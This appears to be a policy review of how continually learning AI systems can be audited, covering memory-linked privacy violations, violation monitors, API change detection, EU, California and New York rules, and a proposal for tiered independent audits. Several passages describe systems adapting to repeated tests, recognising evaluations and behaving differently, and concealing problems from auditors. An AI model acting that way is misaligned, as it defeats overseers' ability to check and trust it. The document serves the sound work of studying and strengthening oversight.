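Making tests realistic is a more immediate problem. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that evaluators can produce a large artificial memory but will find it much harder to imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work.

Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments of their own. The closest thing to a trial is *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which tested office assistants with eight kinds of memory. The researchers replayed up to about 4,000 harmless interactions at a simulated medical practice or university office. Every 200 interactions, they gave the assistant the same 40 requests and compared its answers with those of an assistant without memory.

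For most kinds of memory, violations, such as an assistant putting one patient's details into a reply to another patient, became more common as the memory grew. Memories that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30–50%, while one that kept only recent material had rates of about 10–20%. These rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused problems in a pilot.

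The fixed requests were essential. When the researchers instead ran an assistant on the real emails of an employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations rose with or without memory because the emails had become more sensitive. An auditor who only counted incidents over time would have wrongly blamed the memory.

Some evidence also suggests that changing the order of interactions does not make these systems behave chaotically. The upward trend remained when the interactions were shuffled, so what the assistant had stored mattered more than the order in which it arrived. However, one kind of memory behaved quite differently after a full shuffle, and the evidence does not cover systems that change their weights.

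Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that uses the memories an assistant has just retrieved to predict a violation before the assistant answers. The monitor caught 97–98% of violations, but judging by its scores, roughly half of its warnings were false. It predicts violations only in the next answer, a much more modest task than forecasting how the assistant will behave next month.

Until such forecasts exist, Pacchiardi and colleagues' most practical suggestion is probably to limit how much a system can learn before someone checks it again. Such a limit requires no forecast, but developers would have to adopt it voluntarily and would lose some of the benefit of continual learning.

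### When every user's copy is different

Copies of a system with different memories can behave very differently. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories of a user's personality traits, such as impatience or concern about costs. These memories led all eight models tested to choose worse settings when using other software, even though the traits were irrelevant to the task. This happened in 38–83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5–12% with neutral memories. The scenarios were designed as a stress test, so everyday rates are probably lower.

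The best method is to test a random sample of the copies in use. If 299 randomly chosen copies all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of copies would fail. The provider can run the tests automatically and share only the scores, so the auditor doesn't have to read users' stored memories.

With a million users, though, "fewer than 1%" still allows nearly 10,000 bad copies. These may also belong to similar users, such as those who write in the same minority language. The auditor can sample such groups separately, but only the groups they have thought to check.

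Bharti and colleagues' work could help auditors combine the results. If an auditor runs a betting test on each of 1,000 copies, the standard correction for multiple tests raises the threshold for each one from 20 to 20,000 euros, so a slight decline in every copy would be easy to miss. If the auditor instead multiplies the amounts, 1,000 copies with 1.01 euros each give about 21,000, far above the product's threshold of 20. Averaging the amounts works better when just a few copies are very bad. Multiplication assumes that the results are independent, so each copy should get its own test cases. Bharti and colleagues tried these methods on synthetic and real data, but not on users' personal copies of a system.

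### When the system learns from the audit

A system that keeps learning can also learn from the tests auditors give it. Chan warns that models might adapt to repeated evaluations, especially if the results feed into the learning signal. A hiring tool that receives the same 200 fictitious CVs every Monday could get better at scoring those CVs without treating real applicants any better.

Auditors can prevent this kind of learning by testing a copy that can read its memory but not add to it, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, and then deleting the copy. For a system that changes its weights, auditors would switch off the weight updates during the test.

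This doesn't stop the provider's own decisions from adapting the system to the test. If a provider discards every version that fails, the surviving versions will increasingly be ones that happen to suit that test, even though none of them learned from it. With 1,752 candidates a year, the effect could be considerable. An outside auditor can reduce it by keeping some cases secret, replacing them regularly and telling the provider only whether a version passed. But new cases make it harder to compare results from month to month, and a provider told only that a version failed has little information to help it fix the fault.

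A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their simulations. Test cases copied from real use are harder to recognise, but auditors cannot be sure that the system is unable to tell them from real use.

### When the right answers come late

A lender may wait two years to find out whether a borrower repays. Vadlamani and colleagues list delayed or missing outcome data among the main difficulties of auditing systems in use, but offer no specific remedy.

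The part of the disagreement method that needs no labels is the best available substitute. Suppose this week's credit tool and an older version whose results are known make the same decision for 99% of a group of applicants. This week's tool can then be at most one percentage point less accurate on that group than the older version, whatever happens to the loans. The provider should compare the two versions directly instead of adding up the limits from week-to-week comparisons. After 104 weeks, limits of one point each would total 104 points, which is useless because accuracy can't fall by more than 100.

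Comparing a new version with an older one can mislead auditors, because the older version's record may be out of date, for example after a recession. A new version that agrees with the older one would then be just as bad, and one that had correctly adapted would look suspicious.

Auditors can also use what Chan calls metamorphic testing, which checks whether answers stay the same when they should. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws by night as well as by day, even if the laws change. A credit score shouldn't change when someone reorders the documents in an application. Auditors can run these tests without outcome data, but Chan notes that nobody has yet applied them to continual learning and that they probably won't be enough.

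### When outsiders can only ask questions

Journalists and academics usually can't see a commercial model's weights, training data or logs. They can still send it questions and watch for changes in the answers.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes in a language model. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent each service the letter "x", asked for one token in reply and compared the reported values over time. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of additional training. Checking a service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

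The researchers then monitored 189 live services from 10 companies every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No company confirmed any of them. The researchers describe what happened with four of the companies. Two didn't reply and two wouldn't share details, although one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the services reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, reported the necessary values. Companies can also obstruct the test, for example by recognising the test question or refusing such short requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for questions on which a model is almost evenly split between two replies, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter how often each reply appears. According to *Behavioral Fingerprints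 for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), auditors may have to find new questions of this kind after each change. That paper instead uses a fixed set of questions for every model, which would suit a frequently changing system better.

Auditors of a system that is supposed to change need a test that detects only the changes that matter, because an alarm for any change would go off almost constantly. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) developed a sequential test with an adjustable tolerance and used it to look for changes in toxic language and translation quality. The test needed hundreds of questions, but it could ignore harmless variation.

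Outsiders also have access only to their own copy of a system. A researcher testing a chatbot from a new account with an empty memory cannot see how it behaves after a year of use by someone else. Volunteers could run test questions from their own accounts, but they may not be typical users, and the questions might stay in the chatbot's memory.

### Which methods have auditors tried on live systems?

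| Method | Tried on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Betting tests | Simulated and already labelled data | A pass depends on the auditor's skill |
| Disagreement testing | Replayed data; language models up to 1.4 billion parameters | Open-ended answers |
| Simulated histories with repeated tests | Assistants and agents in the laboratory | Realistic long-term use; changing weights |
| Long-range forecasts of behaviour | Proposal only | May be impossible for some systems |
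| Change detection by outsiders | 189 live services | Doesn't show whether a change is harmful |

Facchini's repeated fairness audit also used live services and did measure a harm, but with only three rounds in 13 months.

A provider with a new version every five hours could already combine several of these methods. If it spreads 3,000 randomly chosen test cases evenly over the year and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the *average* failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. Running 3,000 cases on every version would take 5.3 million. But spreading 3,000 cases over the year gives each version fewer than two, so a version that failed 10% of the time for five hours would probably go unnoticed. Running a fixed set of automatically scored questions on every version could catch a decline that large, and human reviewers could then concentrate on the versions with unusual results.

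## Who audits general-purpose models, and when must they look again?

The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all call for a new or updated report after an important change to a general-purpose model, but they largely let the developer judge which changes are important. The EU also expects outside evaluators to test many of the most advanced models. A proposal from January 2026 would give independent auditors much more access and make their certificates lapse when a model changes, but experts haven't agreed how big a change should make them lapse.

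### The EU's Code of Practice

A general-purpose model has no single purpose to assess, so the AI Act has separate rules for these models. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the strictest rules.

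According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's text, the provider writes a Model Report before releasing a model. In it, the provider explains why the risks are acceptable, including the risk that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For example, a provider might write that its explanation depends on a person approving every program the model runs. If the provider later stopped requiring that approval, it would have to update the report.

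More generally, the provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer and serious incidents. Better test methods can also trigger an update, so even a frozen model's report may need updating.

The provider normally has a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report. But if a deliberate change to the model makes the update necessary, the provider must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. This distinction works poorly for a model that learns from use, because the provider deliberately let the model learn but didn't choose what it learned. If a learned change doesn't count as deliberate, the provider can release it first and report later, which gives it more time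 for changes nobody reviewed than for changes its staff planned.

Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. Because the model is compared with how it was at the last report, this rule can catch small changes that add up to a large one, though it may take six months.

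*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission on a draft of the Code in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to assessments every six months. It argued that they would divert safety engineers into "producing redundant documentation", and that companies should report only after major shifts in risk. The complaint is fair for a frozen model, and the exceptions in the final Code largely address it. But for a model that keeps learning, dropping the deadline would make reporting depend only on the provider's own view of which shifts are major.

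The European Commission's AI Office receives the reports almost unredacted, normally within five business days of an update. The Commission's powers to demand information, examine models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers publish a summary only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

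Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the provider has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code suggests that most of these evaluations need at least 20 business days. A model that changed every five hours would have about 134 versions in that time, so the evaluators would need a fixed copy. Using a fixed copy would also satisfy the Code's rule that providers can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

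### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. The Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional cases. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

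Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure creates a presumption that it does. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says the guidelines are non-binding but will guide enforcement.

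Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, because stored memory and new tools can change behaviour without any training. It is also unclear how the test applies to continual training. If a company retrains a model every day using 0.1% of the computing power used for the original training, it exceeds the limit after 334 days if the updates are added together, but never does if each is counted separately.

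The original provider doesn't have to apply this test because, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), its later changes to a model are part of that model's life cycle and never create a new model. For the most advanced models, the Code's rules on updating reports cover these changes.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one (Mayer Brown, 2025). Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must review it at least once a year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days (McGuireWoods, 2025).

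The law doesn't define how much modification is substantial. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that each large developer's framework must describe how the developer decides. For example, a developer might promise a new report whenever a model's score on a test of hacking skills rises by ten points.

That promise could have legal force. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer to "comply with" its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, which would presumably include a company ignoring its ten-point rule. But the requirement also gives companies a reason to write vague rules, which are harder to break.

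According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill became law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. However, New York's Department of Financial Services could use its broad rulemaking power to define what counts as a substantial modification, which the legislators left undefined. Congress is considering several frontier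 AI bills but has passed none.

| Rule | What prompts another look | Who decides | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Case for safety materially undermined; six months for the most capable models | Provider | AI Office; outside evaluators for many models | A summary, where necessary |
| EU one-third test | Modification uses more than a third of the original computing power | Modifier, at first | Commission, if it investigates | Nothing if below the limit |
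| SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | Developer, under its own criteria | Attorney general, without independent verification | Transparency report and framework |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New or substantially modified model | Developer, unless the regulator sets a definition | Department of Financial Services, without independent verification | Transparency report and framework |

### Models that stay inside the company

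Companies also use their models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Anthropic's chief executive reported in 2025 that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. Kwon and Casper argue that internal models can change particularly fast because no outside customers need a stable version and no release date prompts a test.

Suppose a company assesses an internal AI research assistant in January. In February, staff fine-tune it every day on the company's code, connect it to more software and let it start training runs. The company can call each step minor, so no step triggers a review. By March, the assistant can do far more than the version the company assessed. Staff may also have copied it for other teams, and each copy will then change differently.

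California and New York both require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. These summaries should eventually mention the assistant's new abilities. But regulators receive confidential summaries rather than test results, and Kwon and Casper find no independent way for regulators to verify them. Both laws also refer to models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word.

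Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably covers most internal use of these models, though nobody has tested this. Even if they are right, the Code's six-month deadline applies only to models on the market, not to those used only internally.

This analysis of legal texts shows that a company could let a model change beyond what its assessment covered without breaking the rules, but not that any company has done so. Outsiders would struggle to find such a case, so Kwon and Casper consider whistleblowers essential. They note that California's law protects whistleblowers, while New York's has no equivalent provisions.

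One remedy would be to require a review when a model starts doing important work or gains access to sensitive systems. This targets the risk well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of what the model does. They could more easily verify when a model has used a set amount of computing power. Requiring a review at that point might catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, but it would prevent a company from avoiding review by calling every step minor.

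### A proposal for independent audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, using information that the public can't see. They describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Length | Auditors' access | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
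|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, including weights; continuous monitoring; any decision or process | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
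| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Unknown ways to evade the checks |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the two highest levels might follow in 2027, but only with heavy investment.

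Companies had already tried parts of this. Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, to review a pilot report on the sabotage risk from two of its Claude models. OpenAI let outsiders comment on drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR has also read an unredacted safety document so that it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. But most outside assessments covered particular models, and Brundage and colleagues knew of none that explicitly examined a leading company's safety culture.

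Access is the most sensitive part of the proposal. The lobby submission on the EU Code also objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models, and companies have good reasons to fear leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored computers, as separate teams do when they read confidential documents before a merger. This seems workable, since companies already share secrets with their financial auditors.

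Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, that could gain from a larger auditing market. The proposal may still be right, but this is a reason to be careful with its timetable and costs, which the paper itself calls very uncertain.

### Certificates that lapse

Nobody could give every version of a fast-changing model even the lightest of these audits. At $300,000 each, auditing a new version every five hours would cost about $526 million a year. Brundage and colleagues instead match each type of review to the speed of what it covers:

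- Auditors examine slow-moving elements, such as governance and safety culture, in depth once or twice a year.
- They review training runs, releases and serious incidents when these happen.
- Software continuously monitors the model's behaviour, its settings and how people use it.

For CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, auditors might interview the safety staff every spring and examine any new learning method before the provider introduces it. Software would run a fixed set of tests on every version.

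Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. It would also state what counts as a material change. If one occurred, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change.

A certificate that names one version would be almost useless for CodeBot, because it would lapse at the next update. A better certificate would name the learning method, the tests that every version must pass and the limits on the results, much as a change plan does for a medical device. It would then stay valid through ordinary updates and lapse when a version's results went outside the limits.

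Brundage and colleagues write that there is "not yet consensus on what should trigger re-certification", for example how much a model's capabilities must change. AI auditors have no common unit for measuring such changes, whereas financial auditors can measure errors in money. A five-point rise on a general coding test may matter less than a one-point rise in how often a model helps with cyberattacks. The EU's Model Reports could be a starting point, because each provider must state in them the conditions under which its case for safety would fail. The AI Office could check which conditions recur across companies.

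### Regulate the company or the model?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the company's risks. Auditors might test a public chatbot and find it safe while a large customer uses a version with fewer safeguards. A model that is safe on its own can become dangerous when staff connect it to new tools. If thieves steal the weights, they can run the model without the company's filters.

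Continual learning seems to strengthen this argument, because findings about a company's processes go out of date more slowly than findings about its models.

But Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning could also undermine the regulation of companies. At present, the developers of the most capable models also know the most about them, which makes developers an obvious target for regulation. If models learn from use, some of the important changes will happen later, while the models are being run by users who know less and can't do the same tests. A university laboratory could gradually and unintentionally teach its copy something dangerous, and even a perfect audit of the developer's original training wouldn't find it.

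The seriousness of this objection depends on where the copies run. If they all run on the developer's computers, the developer can test them, restrict what they learn from and restore earlier versions. Regulators could then control how developers allow their models to change, a possibility that Wilf-Townsend also raises. If users download the weights and train them on their own machines, the developer may never know what those copies learned. Company-level regulation therefore still makes sense for hosted models, but for downloaded ones regulators would also need rules for users and for the firms that adapt models. Monitoring individual copies could also expose what people tell them.

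### Who is liable for what users teach a model?

Wilf-Townsend doesn't settle who should pay when an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally teaches a tool to discriminate: the agent, the model's developer or the software firm that adapted the model for insurers. Of the three, the firm should be best placed to know both the tool and the industry's particular legal risks.

A sensible starting point is to hold liable whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. If the software firm hosts the agents' copies, that is probably the firm, because it can run the same discrimination test on all of them. The results would also help identify the cause. If one copy in 1,000 discriminates, a likely cause is the way that agent used it, but if 400 do, the firm's design or the developer's model is more likely to be the cause.

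Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding users liable when they deliberately train a model to break the law, but points out that such users may be hard to find or unable to pay damages. It is less clear how much responsibility the developer should share for building a model that people could change in this way. A developer that set no limits on the model's learning and had no way to undo it would have a weak defence.

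### Who pays the auditors?

Developers mostly take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and have a lot of influence over their terms. An evaluator who publishes harsh criticism may not get access to the next model, even if their fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become rubber stamps, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

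The EU Code requires outside evaluators to have no financial dependence on the provider, but gives no figure for what counts as dependence. In other fields, a common warning level is one client paying 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A single $1 million AAL-2 contract would put an AI auditor that earns $5 million a year above both levels.

Some safeguards would still let the developer pay the auditor. Auditors could disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait for a set period before moving to or from a company they audit. A public body could inspect their work, as one has done for US financial auditors since the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. These measures would make a biased audit riskier for the auditor, but the auditor would still want to keep the client.

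An insurer or a regulator could pay the auditors instead. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they have little reason to look for harms that their policies don't cover. A regulator could pay auditors from a levy on developers. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its disclosure rules, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, although that money isn't for audits. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

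Strict independence rules could also leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating frontier AI safety at specialised non-profits and government institutes, and many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other specialists help if they disclose their shares.

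Who pays the auditor matters more when a model keeps learning, because the audit has to continue. A firm that monitors a model for several years has more income to lose by offending the developer than one that tests it for three weeks. The proposal therefore bars the audited company from paying the auditor at AAL-3, where continuous monitoring becomes extensive.
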